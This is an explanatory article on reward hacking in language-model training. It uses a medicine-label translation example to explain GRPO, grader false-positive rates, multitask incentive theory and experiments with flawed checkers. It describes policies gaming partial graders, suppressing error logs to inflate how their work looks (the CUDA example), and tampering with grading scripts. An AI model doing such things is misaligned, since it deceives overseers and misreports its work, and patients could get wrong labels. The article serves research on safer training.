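# Reward hacking when the grader only partly understands the output

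## Training a model against a grader that partly understands it

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, happens when a system that learns from a score finds ways to raise it without improving what the score was meant to measure, and perhaps while making it worse. The problem is older than language models, but it takes a particular form in them because their training scores often come from graders that can assess only part of the output. For example, a reviewer may have taken only a year of evening classes in the language, a set of software tests may cover only a handful of inputs, or an editor may be unable to check the pharmacology in a text.

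Suppose a pharmacy wants a language model to translate medicine labels from English into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One label reads "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours, with food." The model already learned passable Tigrinya in pretraining, when it was trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, the model writes translations, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring translations more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a few lines of code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a way of choosing outputs.

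### Where the scores come from

The best-known arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the policy against that reward model. For the pharmacy, the second step means showing assistants who know some Tigrinya two translations of the same label and asking which is better. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers translation A to translation B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score, so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison.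 The policy then trains on the reward model's scores instead of the assistants' judgments, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. If the assistants reliably preferred the longer translation, the reward model will learn to give longer translations higher scores.

A cheaper grader is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the label and the translation and returns a score or a preference. It is called a reference-free judge when it has no correct translation to compare with. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and of one AI judgement at less than a cent. The same book gives a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Bias is more worrying than noise when training a policy, because the policy can learn errors that recur.

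The third arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses an automatic check. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. In programming, the check runs the code against tests. The pharmacy could write a program that accepts a translation if it is in the Tigrinya script, has no leftover English, and contains the numerals 2 and 8. Lambert says that most projects in mathematics and code manage without a learned reward model because over-optimisation is not much of a danger there. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that automatic checks are objective but narrow, because a check on the final result does not reward sound steps, so a model can still pass by guessing or inventing its reasoning.

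Developers mix all of these. A common recipe in 2026 is to train several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then distil them into one final model by training it to imitate them. Many graders can therefore influence a single product.

### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a popular algorithm that uses scores to update a model. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each output's score with the group's average. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists a default of eight outputs per prompt in version 0.22.1 of the training library.

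Say the policy writes eight translations of the label, and the pharmacy's script accepts five (score 1) and rejects three (score 0). The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each output then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

An accepted translation gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.48, or about +0.77, and a rejected one gets about −1.29. In proportion to these numbers, the algorithm makes the wording of the five accepted translations more likely and that of the three rejected ones less likely. It also clips the update to limit how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. It then moves on to the next label, and the small changes accumulate over many steps.

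In the usual form of this procedure, one score covers the whole output, so every word in it receives the same advantage. A mistranslated word inside an accepted label is reinforced as much as the correct words around it. If the script accepts all eight translations, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that label. Many developers therefore pick prompts in advance that the starting model solves some of the time, often between 20% and 80%. With a faulty grader, this solve rate is only the rate at which outputs are accepted, whether or not they are correct.

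Older recipes added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which made strange high-scoring outputs less likely. Hugging Face now sets this penalty to zero by default, following common practice. The algorithm also doesn't require a sensible score. For example, the demonstration in the documentation trains a model to use as many different letters as possible.

### True and false positives

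So far, only the script has scored the translations. Suppose the pharmacy now sends the same eight translations to two pharmacists fluent in Tigrinya, with no time limit. Their verdict is the gold label, the best available judgement of whether an output is right, and it is kept separate from the training score. They find four translations right and four wrong.

| | Right by gold label | Wrong by gold label |
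|---|---|---|
| **Accepted by the script** | 3 true positives: correct labels | 2 false positives: "8 tablets every 2 hours" |
| **Rejected by the script** | 1 false negative: correct, but with the numbers written as words | 2 true negatives: the interval is missing |

The two dangerous labels contain a 2 and an 8, so they pass. GRPO gives them the same advantage, +0.77, as the three good labels. The correct label that spells out its numbers gets −1.29.

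The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, here two out of four, or 50%. The false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here one in four. False negatives do damage by discouraging right outputs, but *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that false positives, which reward wrong outputs, have a more direct connection to reward hacking.

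The FPR is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, which differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 40%. If the policy improved until 90 of every 100 translations were right, and the script's error rates stayed the same, the script would accept about 68 right translations and 5 wrong ones. Only 7% of the accepted translations would be wrong, but the FPR would still be 50%. A low share of errors among accepted outputs may therefore reflect the policy more than the grader. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes the value of a rejection from that of an acceptance, because some graders' rejections are nearly always correct while their acceptances still include many errors.

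The approval-accuracy gap is also useful for following a policy through training. It is the share of outputs the grader accepts minus the share that are right. The script accepts 62.5% of outputs and the pharmacists accept 50%, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points.

The harm from a given FPR depends on what the errors have in common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) works out the mild case, in which the grader errs at random, at a rate that depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. In the pharmacy example, a right output then scores 0.75 on average (one minus the false-negative rate) and a wrong one scores 0.5 (the FPR). Comparing outputs within the group cancels what their scores share and leaves a difference of 0.25. This is a quarter of the difference a perfect grader would give, but it still favors right outputs.

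The script's errors are systematic, though, so a policy can exploit them. It accepts every label with the dose and interval swapped and rejects every label with the interval missing. If the policy swapped the two numbers instead of leaving out the interval, all four wrong translations would pass. The script would accept seven of eight, up from five, while the pharmacists still approved four. The FPR would rise from 50% to 100% with no change to the script, and the approval-accuracy gap would rise from 12.5 points to 37.5. An FPR measured before training describes the grader's performance on the errors the policy was making then.

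### What is wanted, what people approve, and what scores

The swap would count as reward hacking under the definition at the start of this section, because the score rises and the translations get no better. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers only cases where training degrades the true objective while the score goes up. The wider definition is useful in practice because it also covers a policy that has stopped improving while its score keeps rising.

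Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on labels that were not in its training data, because it has learned a general skill other than the intended one.

To say where a hack takes place, it helps to separate three layers of reward, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, do:

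- What is wanted. The patient reads the label and takes the right dose. Experts without a time limit can usually establish this, at a price that rules out doing it for every output.
- What a conscientious person approves in the time available. A pharmacy assistant with some Tigrinya and three minutes per label will catch a missing interval but may miss a wrong verb.
- What earns the training score. This is the script's verdict or the reward model's number, a cheap stand-in for the assistant.

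A policy can exploit the gap between the training score and human approval. A string of Tigrinya letters containing a 2 and an 8 would pass the script, but any assistant would reject it. Wen and colleagues argue that such failures do less harm, because people who recognise bad output can refuse to use it. The gap between human approval and what is wanted is more troublesome. A fluent label with the wrong verb passes the script, and the assistant who would normally report an error approves it.

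A grader's measured error rate also depends on what a team chooses to have it grade. If a student's answer is correct but the working is nonsense, accepting it is a false positive when the reasoning matters too, but not when only the answer matters. Two teams can therefore report different error rates for the same grader.

### Partial understanding

A grader partly understands an output when it perceives some of the output's properties reliably and others poorly or not at all. The pharmacy's script reads numerals perfectly and relations between them not at all. The assistant recognises common words and misses fine distinctions of grammar. Properties that a grader can perceive without following the content, such as length, fluency, layout or a confident tone, are surface features. Some wrong outputs have more than a good surface. "Take 2 tablets every 6 hours" is a plausible error: its content,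 and not only its form, looks right to a grader who doesn't have the prescription to hand. (There are formal models of graders with limited sight, which make this precise.)

An old example from robotics shows that the problem can occur without language. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object using human judgements of flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it.

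A grader that understands the output but has the wrong goals can cause failures that look similar from outside but need a different fix. A dictionary would not help an assistant who notices the swapped dose but approves the label anyway because it sounds friendlier. That assistant needs new instructions or needs to be replaced. Casper and colleagues treat evaluators with the wrong goals separately from evaluators who cannot judge the work. The distinction is less clear when reviewers are tired or hurried. If a reviewer skims past an error they could have found, the effect on training is the same as if they had been unable to see it. Casper and colleagues likewise say that limits on time, attention or care can amount to limits on what an evaluator sees.

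Tampering with a grader is different from exploiting its partial understanding. A policy with access to the pharmacy's computer might rewrite the script so that it accepts everything. The grader's quality then hardly matters, because the policy has bypassed it, and the fix is to lock the files. Wang and colleagues classify rewritten tests and altered logs separately from the exploitation of surface features and of a judge's blind spots. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between flawed rewards and flawed environments, but acknowledges that the line is fuzzy because the scoring rules and the environment's limits together define the task.

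### Four kinds of material

A grader only partly understands an output when checking it takes more knowledge or time than the grader has. This is common with four kinds of material.

*Low-resource languages* have little text or few annotators available for building and checking AI systems. A grader that is weak in such a language can still detect a text's script, length, numerals and familiar names, and whether it looks fluent, but may miss its meaning.

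A grader can see whether a program runs, whether it passes the available tests, and how tidy the code is. The program's behaviour on other inputs is harder to see. An example in Lambert's textbook checks a Fibonacci function at three values, and a program that only stored those three answers would pass.

In *specialist writing*, such as medical advice or a legal memo, a lay grader can see the grammar, organisation, technical vocabulary and authoritative tone, but it takes an expert to tell whether the dose is safe or the cited case supports the argument.

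*Long documents* can be hard to grade fully even when they are in plain language. A grader can judge any page it reads, usually including the opening and the summary, but may not have time to check whether page 12 contradicts page 140 or whether the summary left out the one finding that mattered.

### What training might do

Training a policy against such a grader could have three outcomes. It might teach the policy new ways to please the grader. For example, the translation model might start adding a reassuring line about consulting a doctor, which it never did before, because reviewers who can't follow the rest recognise and like that line. Training might instead make the policy's existing errors more common, so that the swapped dose appears on four labels in eight instead of two. Or it might do neither, because right answers still pass more often than wrong ones and receive most of the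 reinforcement.

GRPO is more likely to amplify a trick the policy already uses than to find a new one, because it can only reinforce what the policy has written. If a swapped dose already turns up in two translations out of eight, it is rewarded at the first step. A trick the policy has never tried can't be rewarded until it appears by chance or many small changes lead up to it. This could still happen in a long training run, which generates a very large number of outputs.

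Developers can look for amplified errors before training by collecting the starting model's mistakes and checking which ones the grader accepts. New tricks appear only once training is under way, so developers have to find them by inspecting the policy during or after training, and can't rely on scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer observes during RLVR is generally not enough to detect the errors a checker has accepted. The pharmacy would see acceptances rise from five in eight to seven in eight, just as it would if the translations were getting better.

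## Writing down what the grader can and cannot perceive

The pharmacy can't tell from scores alone whether its translations are getting better, but it can work out before training where errors are likely to go unnoticed. It lists the properties that make a translation good and sorts them by whether the grader notices them at once, could check them given time or tools, or can't check them at all.

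In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) sort the goals of a recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for users, by how hard they are to measure. Advertising revenue is easy to measure. The quality of users' engagement and the diversity of the content are harder, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard.

### An inventory for one grader

Take the pharmacy assistant who knows some Tigrinya. The assistant has the English label, a dictionary and three minutes per translation.

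| Property of the translation | Can the assistant perceive it? | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya script, no leftover English | At once | A glance |
| Tidy layout, sensible length | At once | A glance |
| Contains a 2 and an 8 | At once | A glance |
| Polite, reassuring tone | At once | Recognising a few stock phrases |
| The 2 belongs to the tablets and the 8 to the hours | At a cost | Reading word by word, about a minute |
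| "With food" is there | At a cost | The dictionary, about two minutes |
| Wording matches the pharmacy's other labels | At a cost | Finding the old labels, about ten minutes |
| The verb means "swallow" and not "chew" | No | A fluent speaker |
| A patient who reads little would take the right dose | No | Trying the label on patients |

The table applies only to this assistant and this time limit. Checking the numerals and the food instruction takes all three minutes, so the assistant will never compare the wording with older labels. If the pharmacy cut the time to thirty seconds, the assistant would do none of the checks in the middle rows. The table should therefore list what the grader will check on an ordinary working day, which may be less than it could check.

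How finely to divide the list is a matter of judgement. "Accuracy" is too coarse an entry here, because the assistant can verify the numerals but not the verb. A sensible rule is to split an entry whenever the grader would perceive one part of it and miss another. Wang and Huang (2026) acknowledge in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the number of quality dimensions depends on who draws up the list, but their main result requires only that the grader covers fewer dimensions than matter.

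### Why the unseen properties lose out

Economists have long studied the same problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Its critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more items of worse quality or neglect the machines.

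The size of the effect depends on whether the tasks compete for the same effort. Suppose a grader gives appearance a weight of 0.8 and content a weight of 0.2, and a model puts effort *a* into appearance and *c* into content. For a language model, effort here means any limited resource that improves a property, such as space on the label or the amount of reasoning before an answer.

If each kind of effort has its own rising cost, the quantity to maximise is:

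0.8a + 0.2c − a²/2 − c²/2

A little more effort on appearance adds 0.8 per unit to the net reward and subtracts *a* per unit, so the best level is *a* = 0.8. By the same reasoning, *c* = 0.2. If the grader had weighted both at 0.5, effort on content would have been 0.5. Effort on content is proportional to its weight and doesn't depend on how much effort goes into appearance.

Now let both kinds of effort draw on one budget, so that the cost depends only on their total:

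0.8a + 0.2c − (a + c)²/2

An extra unit of effort is equally hard on either task, but it raises the reward by 0.8 on appearance and only 0.2 on content. The agent therefore puts all its effort into appearance, giving *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0. It would still put none into content if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. Holmstrom and Milgrom state the general rule that an agent who can move effort freely between two tasks will drop one of them unless an extra unit of effort earns the same reward on both.

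That result depends on the last unit of effort on appearance raising the score as much as the first. Wang and Huang assume diminishing returns instead. If quality grows with the square root of effort and there is one unit of effort to divide, the score is 0.8√a + 0.2√c, where a is the effort put into appearance and c is the effort put into content. The best split gives 16/17 of the effort to appearance and 1/17, or about 6%, to content, which would get half if the weights were equal. Content's share falls much further than its weight, but not to zero, because the first bit of work on a neglected property improves it a lot.

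Some attributes have no weight in the grader's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimises such a score and the process settles, the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The resulting loss depends on how low the minimum is. It has no limit when the omitted attributes can fall far enough and any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

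In the recommender example, the designers reward revenue and engagement quality, and the system's total value to them rises at first. It then levels off and falls as the system further reduces diversity and well-being. An early improvement in true quality therefore doesn't guarantee that further training against the same score will help.

### Does a language model have one budget?

These results are about models with assumed costs, so they apply to the pharmacy only as far as the assumptions do. A medicine label is small, so a reassuring sentence takes space from the instructions, and the two efforts compete. But copying the numerals correctly doesn't make it harder to choose the right verb.

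Improving a property the grader scores can also improve one it doesn't. A policy that learns to parse the English sentence in order to place the numerals may get better at the verb as well. Wang and Huang accept that an unscored property can benefit in this way, which weakens the distortion but removes it only if the two properties are perfectly correlated. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly allow that the case for rewarding teachers for test results gets stronger if teaching basic skills makes higher skills easier to teach. The inventory should therefore record, next to each property the grader misses, whether a policy could satisfy the visible properties without it. For the verb, it could, because a label with the wrong verb can be perfect in every visible respect.

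Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that the best incentive is sometimes none. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If detail is essential, a fixed fee is better than a bonus for punctuality. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a pretrained model already writes passable Tigrinya. If the only available grader perceives little beyond appearance, leaving the model as it is may work better than training it on that grader's scores.

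Wang and Huang propose a way of turning the inventory into a forecast. The developer gives each property a weight for how much it matters, then estimates the weight it has in the grader's score. With a neural reward model, the developer can calculate this from the model's gradients. With a person or a closed LLM judge, the developer can change one property at a time and record how far the score moves. The index for each property is:

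λ × (grader's weight / developer's weight) + (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of the policy's behaviour that the score drives, and the rest reflects the intended goal to the extent that the policy has already learned it. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the pharmacy gives content a weight of 0.8 and appearance 0.2, the reverse of the grader's weights. Appearance then gets an index of 3.7 and content 0.325. A property that the grader doesn't perceive gets 0.1, the lowest possible value, and is most at risk of neglect. The order of these numbers is more reliable than their size, because with a fixed budget the relative weights determine where the effort goes. λ is also hard to estimate, and Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

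### How a grader fills in what it can't see

The multitask argument treats a grader as a set of weights, but real graders also guess about what they can't see, and those guesses affect what training rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI agent did. From that part, the evaluator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events. The evaluator judges the agent's work by its average value under that belief, and chooses between two pieces of work with the same logistic formula that reward models use.

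Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Applied to this evaluator, it produces a reward model that captures how good the work looks, and the policy trains to maximise that apparent value. When work looks better than it is, the difference is the overestimation error. When it looks worse than it is, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does:

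apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation error but actually performs worse. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, and the policy need not intend to deceive.

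Their theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best. If neither policy is best by both standards, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

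The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that both policies are fully optimal, and that the reward model was learned from unlimited comparisons. No actual training run meets the last two conditions. However, the arithmetic also applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, so a run that stops early can produce the same failures.

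### One example of each failure

The paper's example of deceptive inflation is a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows it, the total is −4. The assistant can also suppress the error message, which lowers the total for a failure to −5 because the user would rather know. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time.

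When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after installing the drivers (1 point) or hid a failure (−5 points). An evaluator who thinks these equally likely gives such a log −2 points, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. Averaged over successes and failures, honest logging has a true value of 3.5 points, and the evaluator scores it at 3.5. Suppressing errors has a true value of 3 points, but the evaluator scores it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Honest logging would score higher only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

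In the example of overjustification, the assistant has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success earns 5 more points and failure loses 1. The default setting logs only errors, so success is silent. A verbose setting also reports success, but in a long log that the user would rather not read. The table below subtracts 1 point for that annoyance and uses a one-half chance of success. The last two columns give the apparent value to a sceptic, who thinks a silent log means a 10% chance that the installation succeeded, and to an optimist, who thinks it means a 90% chance.

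| | True value | Apparent value to the sceptic | Apparent value to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant learns from the sceptic's feedback to produce the long log, giving up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work. This is overjustification. With the optimist's feedback, it learns to do nothing, because the optimist already takes silence as a sign of success. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with another.

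A translation model could overjustify too. It might write each dose in both numerals and words so that a doubtful assistant can find it, which would crowd a label that a patient has to read at arm's length.

Lang and colleagues trained agents on both examples with simulated evaluators. The agents changed their behaviour at the predicted level of suspicion in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the evaluator's beliefs, which they knew exactly because they had written them. The correction led to the best policy in three of four cases, once by luck. In the fourth case, several sets of values would have produced identical feedback, so knowing the beliefs exactly was not enough to identify the evaluator's values.

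### From missing observations to missing understanding

Lang and colleagues study evaluators who don't see everything, and leave evaluators' limited time and expertise to later work. The pharmacy assistant sees the whole translation and still misses the wrong verb. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the framework to such cases, with the example of an attempted mathematical proof that an evaluator can read in full but isn't competent to judge.

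The 2025 version rejects as unrealistic the assumption that the evaluator assigns probabilities to whole courses of events. Instead, the evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "the proof is correct", and has a belief about how strongly each one is present. The true value of an output is the sum of its actual features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. Its apparent value is the same sum with the believed features in place of the actual ones. If the assistant believes the verb is right when it is wrong, the translation's apparent value exceeds its true value by the value of a correct verb.

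The equation linking apparent and true value still holds, because it uses only those two numbers for each output. By the same argument as before, a policy that looks better but is worse must inflate, overjustify or both. If a grader's verdicts vary because the grader is tired or hurried, the average verdict can be used as the apparent value.

The remedy doesn't carry over as well. Lang and colleagues hope that developers will ensure evaluators observe everything, and an evaluator who could see the suppressed error message would stop rewarding its suppression. But showing the assistant more Tigrinya doesn't help if the assistant can't read it. An evaluator looking at an empty log also knows that something may be missing, whereas someone who misreads a verb may not realise that anything is in doubt, which makes appropriate scepticism harder to learn.

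### Acceptance and accuracy

Many graders only accept or reject. Overestimation then means accepting a wrong output, and underestimation means rejecting a right one. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, the share of right outputs that the grader accepts. The grader's acceptances come from right outputs and wrong outputs, so:

acceptance = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Suppose 60 of every 100 translations are right, the TPR is 0.95 and the FPR is 0.30. The grader accepts 57 of the 60 right translations and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 69%. If training doubles the FPR to 0.60 and changes nothing else, the grader accepts 24 of the wrong ones and acceptance rises to 81%, even though the translations are no more accurate. Acceptance would also rise to 81% if the FPR stayed at 0.30 and accuracy rose from 60% to about 78%.

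Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the approval-accuracy gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, and the second is the share that are right and rejected. The gap is largest when the grader accepts everything, because the first term is then at its maximum, 1 − accuracy, and the second is zero. At 60% accuracy the largest possible gap is 40 percentage points, and the two cases above have gaps of 9 and 21.

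Training can come very close to this limit. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the model had seen examples of copied hints before RL began. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The gap was 97.2 points out of a possible 97.8. The researchers planted the shortcut deliberately, so the result doesn't show how close training usually comes to the limit. Some self-play experiments, in which a model trains against copies of itself, also approach it.

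A small gap can hide many errors, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances offset each other. With 60% accuracy, a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30, the grader rejects 12 right translations and accepts 12 wrong ones out of 100 translations. The gap is zero because acceptance equals accuracy, but 12 patients in 100 would still get a wrong label. A team should therefore record how often each error occurs, as well as the difference between the two.

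The FPR depends on which errors the policy makes, as the script's swapped doses showed, and the inventory helps to predict how it will change. Suppose the assistant always catches a missing interval but accepts 90% of labels with the wrong verb. If a third of the policy's errors are wrong verbs and the rest are missing intervals, the FPR is 0.30. If wrong verbs grow to two thirds of the errors, it rises to 0.60. To predict that change, the pharmacy needs a separate acceptance rate for each kind of error in its table. For graders that compare two outputs, the counterpart of the FPR is selection error, which is how often they prefer the worse output.

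## Testing the grader before training

The usual way to test a grader is to run it on outputs that experts have already marked and count how often it agrees with them. A high score can be misleading because those outputs are fixed, while a policy in training moves towards whatever the grader accepts. Even if the pharmacy assistant agreed with the pharmacists about 95% of last year's translations, the policy could still learn to write wrong translations that the assistant accepts. It is more useful to find out which wrong outputs the grader accepts and how likely the policy is to write them.

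### Why average accuracy misleads

A grader's accuracy figure averages its scoring errors over a collected set of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, explains why a small average error does not protect against reward hacking. Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, including those that score highly only because the grader overrates them. Such outputs may have been rare or absent in the collected set, so they had little or no effect on the average.

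Suppose a grader is right about 990 of 1,000 translated labels, an accuracy of 99%, and its ten mistakes are all labels with a swapped dose that it accepted. A policy that learned to swap every dose would get only wrong labels, and the grader would accept them all. The 99% doesn't limit how many wrong labels the grader could accept, because it depends on swapped doses staying rare. Error rates can also change just because the policy gets better at writing. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reference-free judge whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

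Average accuracy can mislead in the other direction too, because some errors do little harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs gain probability under policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the pull on an output at any moment is:

probability of the output × (its score − the average score)

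If the grader overrates a bad output but still scores it below average, training generally makes that output less likely anyway. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never writes also have little effect. However, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an output's rarity gives a long run much less protection than a short one. Some errors even help. For example, marking down a mediocre output that the policy writes often can stop the policy from settling on it.

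Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models against 13 reward models and measured how much the outputs improved, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They also measured each reward model's ranking accuracy, which is how often it ranks the better output first. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory.

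A perfectly accurate grader can still be bad for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training becomes extremely slow when the scores for a policy's outputs hardly vary. The same reward model may give one policy's outputs widely spread scores and another's nearly equal scores, so testing the grader without the policy it will train can't reveal this problem.

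### Delay, plateau and collapse

The pattern of a grader's errors can matter more than their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to the checker and still measure how many answers were actually correct. The table shows the percentage of new problems answered correctly after training. Before training, the two models scored about 21% and 16% at the temperature used in training.

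| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

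Random errors mostly delayed learning, although they lowered OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points. When the checker rejected a format, the models learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. When it accepted near misses or answers with "Certainly", training stalled because the checker soon accepted almost everything, which left the models nothing to learn from. When it accepted answers with "python", the models collapsed into writing code-like text followed by an invented result, which the checker rewarded.

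The single words "Certainly" and "python" both guarantee acceptance, but they come with different behaviour. A model that opens with "Certainly" still does the sum. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by calculating each trigger word's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the word. A negative value means that these outputs are worse than the policy's average.

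They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs, and rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt endlessly, with a final true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% and disappeared during training, so the model reached a true reward of 0.89. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start.

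A checker with a lower error rate can make training worse. In one comparison, training plateaued with a checker that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer. When the researchers limited it to near misses on one side, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided checker trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

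The starting policy also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that had ruined the other models did not harm it. These faults were all artificial and the task was narrow, but the three outcomes recurred with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Selection error and optimistic graders

Selection error is the share of output pairs with different true quality in which the grader scores the worse output higher, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip would score 0.5. The pharmacy's script accepted three of four right translations and two of four wrong ones. Pairing each right translation with each wrong one gives 16 pairs. The script accepts only the wrong translation in two pairs and ties in eight, so its selection error is (2 + 4) / 16, or 0.375. For any grader that only accepts or rejects, selection error equals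 (1 − TPR + FPR) / 2.

The other quantity is the grader's score minus the true value, averaged over outputs. It is positive for an *optimistic* grader, which overrates outputs on average, and negative for a *pessimistic* one. Both measures need a true value, which is usually hard to get.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on access-control rules, which allow or block an action by a software agent, such as sending an email. The rules depend on features of the request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. Only 124,416 combinations of these features are possible, so a program can check them all. The policy (the model being trained) sees a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

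The true reward depends on whether the explanation cites the features that caused the decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it would be enough. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is:

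2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers damaged this exact grader in seven ways. To test each version, they had a program write six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests: a complete minimal reason, half of one, every feature, the decision with no reason, the wrong decision, and irrelevant features only. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. Its true reward before training was 0.731. Two numbers in the last column come from two runs.

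| Grader | Fault | Selection error | Average gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
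| Noisy reader | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
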